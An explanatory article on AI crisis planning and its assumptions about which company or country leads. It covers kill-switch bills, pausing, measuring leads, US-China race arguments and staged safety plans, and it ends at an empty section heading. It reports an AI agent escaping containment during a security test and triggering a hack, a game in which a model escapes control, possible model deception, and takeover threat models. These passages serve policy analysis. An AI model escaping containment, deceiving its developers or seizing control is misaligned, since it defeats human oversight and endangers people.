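# AI crisis planning that assumes a particular leading company or country

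## What it means for a crisis plan to assume a leader

A crisis plan for artificial intelligence sets out in advance the decisions, roles and powers for a short period in which AI could cause or prevent a catastrophe. Many such plans assume that a particular company or country will have the most capable AI when they are used. Some authors state this assumption, while others leave it implicit in a legal definition or a list of phone numbers.

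In a simple crisis plan, the chief executive of OpenAI phones the White House to report that a model still in training has done something its developers did not intend and cannot explain. OpenAI stops the training run. The government then makes the stop mandatory, and within days officials inspect the model to check that it is off.

Most of the pieces have at least been proposed. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes the phone call. A developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency, perhaps on a line staffed day and night like the one for nuclear incidents, and the agency would coordinate containment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from July that has not become law, covers the order and the inspection. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down,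 verify the shutdown on site, and fine a company that defied the order up to $20 million a day. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would remain in effect in the meantime.

Something close to the first half of the plan happened that same month. OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped containment during a security test and triggered a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI code. President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). OpenAI immediately halted some of its research systems. It later paused part of its training for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

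The whole plan works only if several things are true about who is ahead. OpenAI must be the first developer to have a dangerous model, or the call will come from the wrong company or never come. The next developer must be far enough behind that stopping for some weeks is useful. The model must be somewhere an American order is binding, with no working copies on other people's machines. Officials also need to know and trust the caller, which is easier if they correctly guessed months earlier who would call. These conditions make up the plan's leader assumption, which is a premise, stated or not, about which company, country or group will be ahead when someone uses the plan.

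### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by automating most research. Planners who expect events to unfold over weeks usually have in mind an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research. Compute is the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models.

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains models at or near the highest capability of the time. The leader is the developer or country whose best model, released or not, is the most capable at a given moment. The capability needed to meet either definition changes as the field advances, which makes both awkward for legislators, who need measurable criteria. The U.S. House of Representatives bill uses dollar thresholds. It applies to systems that took more than $100 million of compute to develop,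 at American cloud prices, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year and offer it to outside users.

A developer at the frontier could pass the capability test but fail the money test, and so fall outside the bill. This could happen to a state project that sells nothing or a company that keeps its best model in-house. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year, which could close this gap. Still, although the bill doesn't mention who is ahead, as drafted it fits a leader that resembles today's large American companies.

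An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. An order to the original developer does not affect copies already on other machines. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can use and alter such models with little oversight, which makes early warning harder. Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its ability. It lets a follower catch up partway cheaply, as long as there is a stronger model to copy.

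### One company, one country, a few Western developers

The narrowest form of the assumption concerns a single company. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice, recruits and customers reward it, and rivals copy it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that this works better for the leading company, which can pull the others along more forcefully, and adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind. The strategy therefore depends partly, but not entirely, on Anthropic being in the lead.

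A plan can instead assume a country. In *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a forum essay, the US President summons the heads of the AI companies and the top national security advisers to an emergency meeting. The model is the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which roughly fifteen people made the key decisions over thirteen days. The group has to settle whether to slow down and what the companies must agree to, then strike a quick and imperfect deal with China, checked with whatever spies, satellites, inspectors and export data already exist. It makes little difference to this plan which company is in front, provided the President can summon its chief executive. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) goes further and folds the work into one project, with a board that would hold authority from Congress to approve or refuse the training of new models. (AGI, artificial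 general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

A plan can assume a leading country other than the United States. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) treats China's emergency management system, which has had a unified framework since the early 2000s, as a foundation for handling AI catastrophes. A plan built on that system assumes that Chinese officials can reach the dangerous model.

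A plan can also assume that the leader will be one of a small group of Western developers, which is broader than assuming a single company and narrower than assuming a country. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia also attended the meeting. The signatories agreed to internal and external audits and to scrutiny by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". An accord like this would still cover the leading model if Google overtook OpenAI, but not if a company that never signed took the lead.

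The more narrowly a plan specifies the leader, the more often events can make its assumption wrong. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

### What a measure can depend on

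Two plans that assume the same leader may fail in different ways if that assumption is wrong, because their measures depend on different things.

Some plans need a particular organisation's cooperation. American officials see OpenAI's models before release because OpenAI agreed to it under a voluntary executive order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Three weeks later, the administration asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Such arrangements bind only the companies that agree to them. Even a government with strong legal powers relies on cooperation at the start of a crisis. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early proposal posted to invite criticism, points out that the laboratory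 has the quickest access to the technical evidence in the first hours, but also has commercial and reputational reasons to settle too soon on a tidy explanation.

Other measures depend on a particular state's legal power. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government issued an export control directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5. *The Law of Stop* (2026) records that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. Such a measure can work without the developer's goodwill as long as the developer is subject to American law, so it would work as well with any other large American company as with Anthropic.

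Other measures depend on the planner being ahead. Slowing down is the clearest example, since a country with a nine-month lead can pause for six months and still be ahead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a fallback if talks with China fail: develop as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. This fallback presupposes a lead. Many competitor-contingent commitments, which are promises that apply only under stated conditions about a company's rivals, have a related weakness, because a company can't tell what it has promised until it knows where it stands relative to those rivals.

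The opening plan mixes all of these. Its phone call depends on cooperation, its order depends on American law, and the value of its pause depends on how far ahead the caller is. If Google were in OpenAI's place, the order would work as before, but the call would depend on whether Google had made the same arrangements. If a Chinese company were, there would probably be no call and no enforceable order, and a halt to American training would leave the most capable model running.

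### Measuring a lead

"Ahead" can refer to time, to test scores or to resources, and the three often disagree.

Lead time is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. People often quote how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The two numbers match only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* estimates in a footnote that China is about six months behind by the second measure, but eight to ten months from matching Mythos once its slower build-up of compute is included. If the United States stopped, the estimate for catching up is ten to fourteen months, because Chinese developers would then have no newer American models to distil or new American progress to watch.

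A score gap is the difference between two models' results on the same test on the same day. If the follower retraces the leader's path after a fixed delay, the gap is roughly

score gap ≈ lag × the leader's recent rate of improvement.

Suppose the leader has been gaining five points a month on a test and the follower is four months behind, so the gap is 20 points. Later, as scores near the test's maximum, the leader gains only half a point a month, and the same four-month lag is a gap of 2 points. Someone looking only at the scores would conclude that the follower had nearly caught up, even though the lag hadn't changed. In an intelligence explosion, capability would rise so steeply that a follower four months behind could have a far less capable system.

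The remaining approach compares inputs, mainly compute, but also researchers and data. Inputs are a better guide to who can train the strongest model next year than to who has it today. A follower that distils well can score nearly as well as the leader with far fewer chips. A leader also spends compute on things that don't raise its scores, such as serving customers or monitoring its own models. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the models it monitors.

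A follower could therefore be four months behind the leader, score nearly as well on a popular test, and have far fewer chips, all at the same time. Someone deciding how long a pause can last most needs to know the lead time. Defenders facing an attack this week care about the current difference in capability, and negotiators of a ten-year agreement would focus mostly on the chips.

### What public releases leave out

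Lags and score gaps are usually measured on models that outsiders can test, and developers do not release everything they have. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from public use over safety concerns. A public version, Fable 5, followed in June. *The Law of Stop* explains that Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, but with filters that passed requests touching cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on those subjects, which are the ones crisis planners worry about most, would have been measuring the weaker model at least part of the time.

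OpenAI concluded on August 7 that its unreleased Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities, and told the public eleven days later. In September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Comparing release dates can understate or overstate a lead. If the leader holds each model back for four months of testing and the follower releases its models on the day training ends, the comparison understates the lead by four months. A secret state project would make the lead look larger than it is. Officials with early access to models see more than the public does, but only from the companies that grant it, so a government's knowledge of who is ahead depends partly on the same cooperation that its plans do.

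### Five positions

Planners have answered this uncertainty in five main ways.

- Plan around an American or Western lead, and put the powers, contacts and inspectors where the most capable models are likely to be.
- Plan around one careful company in front, which can use its position to set the standard for the others and to slow down when it sees danger.
- Plan around two nearly equal powers, as AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* does in recommending that the United States and China together delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040.
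- Prepare for a Chinese lead, in which the most capable model is out of reach of American orders and the decisive first steps fall to Beijing.
- Write a leader-neutral plan, one whose measures keep most of their value whoever is ahead, for instance by testing what a government can do across many different scenarios, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose.

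Planners disagree on three questions. The first is how large the American lead is and how well anyone can predict it. Lifland wants an international deal largely because he thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead; he reads Amodei as expecting a domestic slowdown to be enough. The second is whether the critical moment comes at the leader, which reaches each dangerous capability first, or at a follower, which may reach it later with weaker safeguards or release it as an open-weight model. The third is whether the laws, access and working relationships built around the old leader would be of any use with a new one if the lead changes hands.

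## The case for planning around an American or Western lead

The simplest reason to plan around the United States is that its companies make the most capable models. There is also a more ambitious argument, that an American lead would itself make a crisis less dangerous, because a country well ahead of its rivals can afford to slow down when something goes wrong. It rests on four premises:

- The United States, alone or with its allies, is ahead.
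- Government policy can keep it ahead.
- Developers can turn spare time into safety, for instance by pausing while they work out why a model misbehaved.
- The country in front will actually give up some of its lead to do so.

Advocates have written a great deal about how to stay ahead, and much less about why the leader would slow down.

### What a lead could buy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. He compares this advantage to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He argues that with billions of automated scientists at work, a lead of one to three years in AI could produce a similar mismatch, and that in a fast intelligence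 explosion, a lead of months might be enough.

If so, neither side in a close race would dare to slow down. Aschenbrenner writes that with a two-month lead "we have no margin at all for safety", because the United States would rush through its own intelligence explosion for fear of China's. With a two-year lead, he writes, it could use part of that time to move much of its compute to alignment research (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) or to delay for perhaps six months at the critical point.

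If its rival kept going at the same speed, a country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead after a six-month delay, while a country with a two-month lead would be four months behind. Amodei usually puts the American lead at six to twelve months at most, so the delay would use up at least half of it.

Aschenbrenner calls it "fanciful" to hope that a treaty could buy the same time without a lead. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme would not have changed much. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win by secretly breaking an agreement. Aschenbrenner would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would get a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and in return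 would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. The precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, under which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology.

### Staying ahead

Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that the United States had a lead and was about to lose it through poor security. He expected its main advantage to be in algorithms, which spies could steal and which might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. Some people doubt that stolen methods would be much use without practical know-how. Aschenbrenner answers that Chinese companies already know how to run large training jobs, and that someone could explain the key recipes in an hour-long call.

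*The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) proposes a wider set of measures. Both writers worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, and the article discloses that Buchanan now advises companies including Anthropic. They argue that private money built the American lead but can't sustain it alone. Anthropic estimated that AI in the United States would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. China has added over 90 gigawatts of clean capacity in a single month. Immigration also matters, since 70 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, according to a Georgetown University study they cite.

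Under the bargain Buchanan and Collins propose, the government would help companies get electricity, hire foreign researchers and keep out spies. The companies would help the military and intelligence agencies use AI. Buchanan and Collins point out that Britain and France invented the tank, then suffered badly when Germany was the first to master it.

The bargain would also help in a crisis by giving officials some technical understanding and working contacts beforehand. It doesn't depend on any one company staying in the lead, and Buchanan and Collins expect that some firms that now look unstoppable may not last. They want more voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government's voluntary early access to new models has since moved in this direction. CEPA's *AI Confusion* (August 2026) reports that this access comes 30 days before release.

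Buchanan and Collins think a lead could stop authoritarian states from using AI to reshape the global order, but wouldn't solve everything. They call other dangers "trickier to mitigate", including a lone user engineering a pathogen or a well-meant system causing a catastrophic accident. They accept that the government might then have to consider sweeping regulation, even if it slowed innovation.

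Staying ahead is also official US policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its measures include cutting regulation, speeding up permits for data centres, tightening enforcement of chip export controls and gathering intelligence on foreign frontier projects. A crisis planner could learn from that intelligence that the leader had changed. The plan also has sections on responding to AI incidents and on research into controlling AI.

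However, the Action Plan justifies the race by its economic and military benefits, and doesn't treat a lead as time to work on safety. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* (2025) notes that the plan mentions neither AGI nor the danger of losing control of superhuman systems. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan, told the magazine that most people in the administration probably thought the idea of an intelligence explosion was overblown. The plan therefore supports the first two premises, but not Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting them to be true.

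### The 2022 planning exercise

The US government has simulated an AI race with China at least once. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, convened a planning exercise in the White House Situation Room to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI. Sullivan told TIME that the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce took part, along with the White House science office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Officials tried to anticipate each country's moves, then played them against each other to see how the race might go in different circumstances.

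The scenarios ranged from trade wars to real wars and possibly AGI, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* (2026). The details and results are classified, and Sullivan has declined to disclose how the exercise ended, so outsiders cannot tell whether the American side kept its lead or ever chose to slow down.

Sullivan has revealed one of the exercise's assumptions, that the United States would keep its export controls on advanced chips. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful chip, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent. Sullivan told The Verge that not foreseeing such a reversal was perhaps "a failure of imagination on my part". This mattered because Sullivan regards chips as China's main constraint, which would make export controls the policy that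 did most to keep the United States ahead.

Sullivan's later work allows for this. He wrote *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* for *Foreign Affairs* with Tal Feldman, who worked on AI in the Biden administration. The article has eight scenarios for competition with China, as the host noted when Sullivan discussed it on PBS's *Amanpour and Company* in February 2026. Sullivan and Feldman point out that Washington can make catching up easier or harder by loosening or tightening export controls, and they urge officials to plan for "multiple futures rather than one".

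### Would the leader slow down?

Sullivan thinks safety is compatible with trying hard to win, because the point of winning is to have AI that "work[s] for us rather than against us". But people have mostly used the idea of a race to argue for speed. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, warned in 2025 that China would win if the United States hobbled itself with unnecessary regulation. According to Lawfare, the race with China is central to the administration's turn towards deregulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies used the same argument to win policies they wanted, though it acknowledges that some of the people making the argument sincerely believe it.

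A shrinking lead makes the problem worse, because a government that feels it is barely ahead will find it hard to choose tougher safety rules. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the administration's dilemma: tougher rules could slow American developers just as China sped up, while looser ones could let dangerous capabilities out.

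The same administration's interventions over new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 are some evidence on the other side. But both limited who could use a finished model, and there is no sign that either slowed the training of the next one. Limiting access is a much smaller sacrifice than the six-month delay Aschenbrenner has in mind.

TIME also watched 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers in Paris act out an AI race in a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. The players kept putting resources into more capable AI instead of safety research, and in the game's 2027 one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe. The model escaped human control and killed everyone. This ending is weak evidence about the real world, because the game's designers believe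 that powerful AI is near and dangerous and built that belief into the rules. The players' neglect of safety is somewhat stronger evidence, because they chose it themselves.

### One Western project or several

Aschenbrenner hopes an alliance of democracies will hold the lead, and some planners would merge Western AGI development into a single project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, examines whether a merger would help. It starts from the principle that a larger American lead over China weakens the United States' incentive to race. A country has a strong reason not to pause if it expects a rival to overtake it in the meantime, and a large lead makes that less likely.

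Speeding up now could make it easier to slow down later. Suppose the United States is 24 months from AGI and China is 30 months away. If the United States pools its companies' compute and cuts its time to 18 months, its lead grows from six months to twelve. It could then spend six months on safety and still be six months ahead. But if this prompts China to pool its own resources and reach AGI in 22 months, the American lead shrinks to four months, less than the original six.

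Forethought finds several other ways a merger could backfire. A single project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. The project would be harder to steal from, but a more valuable target. Pausing might become harder politically, because the leaders of a project founded to beat China would have trouble explaining why they had stopped. A merger could thus lengthen the lead while making the government less willing to use it for a pause.

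Forethought tentatively opposes centralising AI development, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project tied closely to the US government would have no Western competitors with the expertise to notice wrongdoing, and a small group could more easily use it to seize permanent control. Forethought stresses that it is unsure. It puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many others do, and acknowledges that a higher risk might outweigh its concerns about power.

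Forethought prefers measures that would help whether there is one AI project or several, such as better security and checks that nobody has given an AI system secret loyalties. It also suggests that companies could remain separate but need approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. A government could then order a pause through that body without putting all the most capable AI in one organisation.

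The word "Western" can also overstate the access allies will have to American models. If an allied government's crisis plan relies on the leading American model, it depends on Washington to allow that access. According to CEPA, the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models shut out people from allied countries, and the administration later reversed course. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) described the restrictions as an obstacle to the administration's own goal of exporting American AI, at a time when other countries were increasingly frustrated with American technology and wanted their own AI.

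### What the winner does next

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern assumes for the sake of argument that the United States will reach AGI first, and asks what it would do with a lead of a year or so. Its success would prove to every other country that AGI was possible and give them an urgent reason to build their own. The United States could hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale, seek UN approval for air strikes, or buy China off by sharing the technology. It could also enjoy a year of extraordinary economic growth and do nothing while China caught up. Gwern wants advocates of racing to say which of these they would choose, and why a real government would go through with it.

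The comparison is with the Manhattan Project, which began as a race against Hitler and continued after it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. The United States got the bomb, and soon the Soviet Union wanted one too. Gwern thinks asking the AGIs for a way out won't help if the government has already refused to carry out the only workable suggestions they can offer.

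Aschenbrenner's answer to Gwern is the deal with China, which depends on China believing that it has lost. That might be obvious to both sides if the United States had a two-year lead in the middle of an intelligence explosion. But if the lead were only one year and China had a good chance of stealing the winning model, Chinese leaders might reasonably keep going. They might also attack, and Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives to disable a rival's computing clusters before the rival gets permanently ahead.

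Another difficulty is that the United States has to divide its lead between pausing for safety and persuading China to accept a deal, because it can't use the same months for both. If it has just spent six months of a one-year lead on alignment research, it is in a much weaker position to declare the race over.

### Several races

In Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that the United States and China are in several races at once, including those over frontier models, chips and data centres, global standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not guarantee a lead in the others. He expects an "asymmetric" two-power world, in which American companies stay ahead in the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology around the world and put AI into machines.

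An earlier essay by Kahl and Mitre, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), describes five AI races. The United States may be narrowly ahead in the race to invent AGI, but its position is more precarious in applying AI to national security, applying it across the economy, and supplying it to the rest of the world. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both the United States and China should want to avoid.

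Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence differs from every other technology because whoever has it can quickly catch up in the rest. Automated researchers could design the weapons and run the factories. Whether Kahl or Aschenbrenner is right therefore depends largely on whether an intelligence explosion happens. If progress stays gradual, the United States may never reach a point where it has clearly won and can offer its deal.

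Kahl's argument is a weaker objection to a crisis plan that depends only on where the most capable models will be. Kahl agrees that American companies still make the most capable models, although their lead has narrowed, and that the United States has far more compute. Even a government that didn't expect to win anything could follow two of Kahl and Mitre's recommendations: rehearsing crises that involve catastrophic misuse or AI that escapes control, and sharing information with China about AI incidents and safety.

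### Cheap open models

Planning around frontier models may also be a commercial mistake. Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026) that the United States has bet on leading through frontier models and could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) similarly says that China does not assume the dominant AI power will be the one with the most powerful model.

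Most business work doesn't need the best model. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), one investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries. Chinese open models are already popular with developers, who had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026).

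Popular Chinese models could weaken the American lead by taking revenue from American companies, though popularity alone would not put China ahead at the frontier. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) reports that American companies will spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, expecting each advance to earn enough to pay for the next. If customers choose a slightly weaker model at a fraction of the price, the leader will have less to spend on the next generation, and its lead may shrink even if its rivals have invented nothing better.

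Defenders of the American lead reply that much of this competition is unfair and that policy can address it. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models, and recommended penalizing those responsible. If this is right, Chinese developers would fall further behind if they lost access to American models. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) recommends adjusting export controls and giving American open models more support.

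In July 2025, the Action Plan called for leading American open models. Sixteen months later, the House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States still had no open-weight model that could compete at the price and performance customers wanted. So far, the premise that policy can keep the country ahead has held up better for the most capable models than for the ones many businesses choose.

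The Chinese government may itself reduce the competition American companies face from free models near the frontier. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging approach under which Chinese developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones for domestic use. This would also make it harder for American officials to tell how far behind China was, or whether it was still behind.

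## The case for planning around one careful company in front

A leading company, like a leading country, can use its lead to spend more time on safety, and it can slow down without waiting for a government. Most people who plan around a careful company would prefer an international agreement. But governments may act too late, and one company's lead could then provide the only time anyone has for safety work.

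### A ladder of plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) orders the plans by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to give up for safety. The less political will there is, the less time safety researchers get.

- In Plan A, strong international cooperation gives them about ten years, while AI capability rises slowly and under control.
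- In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for a focused safety effort.
- In Plan C, a leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety, then quickly hands the work over to AI systems, even if the result is somewhat "janky".
- In Plan D, the company as a whole makes little effort, and a small internal team does what it can with a limited share of the compute.

Below these is Plan E, in which almost nobody is trying and the priority is to create some political will.

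Greenblatt estimated the risk that AI systems take control away from people at between 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank, cites a Greenblatt estimate of about 45 percent for Plan D. It describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. Greenblatt has since raised the Plan A estimate to about 19 percent. Such a large change within a year suggests that the estimates are uncertain, though Plan A still looks much safer than Plan D.

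Despite this, Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, after weighing both how likely each level of political will is and how dangerous it would be. The think tank head objects that this treats political will as fixed, when campaigners could raise it. The essay acknowledges an interest, since the think tank does that kind of campaigning.

Each plan also depends on a different fact about the leading company. Plan A works with any leader whose government has joined the agreement. Plan B requires a leader within the US government's reach, and Plan C requires one whose managers will slow down. Plan D requires less of managers, but the leading company must have safety researchers.

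### How Plan C spends a lead

The most detailed version of Plan C is a draft alignment roadmap that accompanies AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The roadmap, which Greenblatt co-wrote, covers what a company should do without the US-China agreement that *AI 2040* recommends.

The roadmap assumes that the company's leadership would make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. The leadership would still lean towards carrying on, and would run a large risk to improve the company's chances of winning. The roadmap also assumes that the company has a lead of 1 to 12 months, after which some competitor, American or foreign, would overtake it.

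At first the company keeps improving its models and prepares. It continues even after AI has roughly tripled the pace of its research, when the models are useful for safety research but also capable enough to cause serious trouble. It pauses only when its models are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, and it then uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy and good at safety work. It then hands off almost everything to AI systems, including building their successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions.

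The company pauses this late because a month of pause is worth more when AI can do more of the research. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), a playbook for a responsible AI company, Joshua Clymer gives the example of AI making safety research ten times as fast for eight months, which would produce more than six years of progress. The expected speed-up in the roadmap is only about three times at the stage before the pause, so a company that stopped then would use up its lead on much slower research. Waiting also means working with increasingly dangerous models in the meantime, and under the roadmap the company accepts some risk of losing control of them in return for more time later.

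The company should not use up its whole lead before the handoff, because the race continues afterward. Its AI systems have to build successors that are at least as trustworthy as they are, and doing this carefully may be slower than doing it recklessly. If no lead remained, they would have to cut corners or let a less careful competitor overtake them. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an earlier safety plan, also thought time would be useful both for producing AI that people can safely defer to and then for letting that AI work out what to do.

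If the company had a few months to spare, its AI systems might find a safety method so easy to adopt that competitors would use it willingly, or the company might persuade governments to require it. The roadmap also lists more alarming ways to stop competitors, including hacking them and taking over the world. A company that is careful not to lose control of its models can still be dangerous to everyone else. Forethought raised a similar concern about a single Western project.

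The company has reason to extend the pause if it sees signs that its models are deceiving it, and to shorten the pause if a competitor is close behind. Meanwhile, it tries to gain more time with outside help, for example by using its AI to develop ways of verifying an international agreement, or by showing governments what the models can do. If this works, Plan C becomes Plan B or even Plan A. This partly answers the objection that the ladder treats political will as fixed.

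According to the roadmap, even if a company followed it, the most likely outcome would arguably still be a takeover by misaligned AI, because a few months is too little time. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project similarly says, in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), that researchers can probably solve alignment, but not in three months. The argument for Plan C is that using a short lead for safety work is better than using none of it that way.

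### Matching China, or letting others pass

The roadmap describes a situation in which slowing down early would have almost no downside. Suppose American companies are coordinating with each other but have poor security, and Chinese developers make progress mainly by using leaked American models and methods. If the Americans slow down, there is less to leak, so the Chinese developers slow down too. American companies could then slow to the pace China would have managed by itself, a policy the roadmap calls "China match". They might never stop completely, or they might match China's pace until their models were ready for the long pause and then use up their remaining lead.

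Slowing down early to match China's pace requires knowing why China is keeping up. If Chinese developers relied mostly on their own research, an early slowdown would use up the American lead. Every leading American company would also have to take part, because a company that slowed down alone would soon fall behind its American competitors.

More drastically, the company could stop improving its models and let others overtake it. It could then put all its staff and chips into safety research and give the results to whichever company was about to hand over to AI. Greenblatt calls this "self-immolation". Sacrificing first place would also be a credible signal to governments and competitors that the company believed its own warnings.

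If the new leader is racing hard, it might ignore any safety method from the research that slowed it down, or apply the method badly. The roadmap treats this as a serious risk, but points out that believing in it is also convenient for a company that wants to stay in front. It considers self-immolation unlikely because chief executives will push hard to keep their lead. Still, self-immolation is the only version of Plan C that doesn't need the careful company to stay ahead, as long as that company can influence the one that replaces it.

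### A six-month lead that turns out to be three

Suppose a company believes it is six months ahead of its nearest competitor when it reaches the point for the long pause. It plans to pause for four months and keep two in reserve. If the competitor continues at the same pace,

lead after the pause = lead before the pause − length of the pause.

The plan works if the company is right about its lead, but not if the lead is shorter or the company is actually second.

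| True position before the pause | Position after four months |
|---|---|
| Six months ahead | Two months ahead |
| Three months ahead | One month behind |
| Three months behind | Seven months behind |

If the company's true lead is three months, the competitor catches up at the end of the third month of the pause, perhaps without the company knowing. If the company then completes its pause and hands over to its AI systems, those systems start a month behind instead of two months ahead.

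If the company had known its true lead and still wanted two months in reserve, it could have paused for only one month. At Clymer's tenfold speed, it would have got ten months' worth of safety research instead of forty. Halving the lead cuts the pause by three quarters because the reserve is fixed, so the whole reduction comes out of the pause. A company with a lead of two months or less couldn't pause at all without using some of its reserve.

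The company might discover its mistake in time. If the competitor released an impressive model two months into the pause, the company could end the pause with one month of its lead left. But it can't count on this, since developers sometimes hold back their best models for months.

If the company is second, the leader will have passed the danger point three months earlier. A leader that didn't pause might already have handed over to its own AI. Pausing would make the second company's model safer, but it wouldn't make the leader's more capable model safer unless the leader adopted the second company's research.

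This subtraction may overstate how much of the lead a pause uses up, because competitors that copy the leader would slow down too. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo expects this of China. The subtraction understates the loss if a competitor steals the paused model, because the whole lead is then gone at once, whether it was three months or twelve.

Six months is also a generous assumption for a single company. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the three-month case is closer to normal. A company could expect a longer pause if the government made its American competitors slow down as well, because it would then only need to stay ahead of China. The roadmap allows for this variant, in which the government does as much as it can for safety without losing to China. But the plan then relies on a country's lead rather than one company's.

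### Where the safety researchers work

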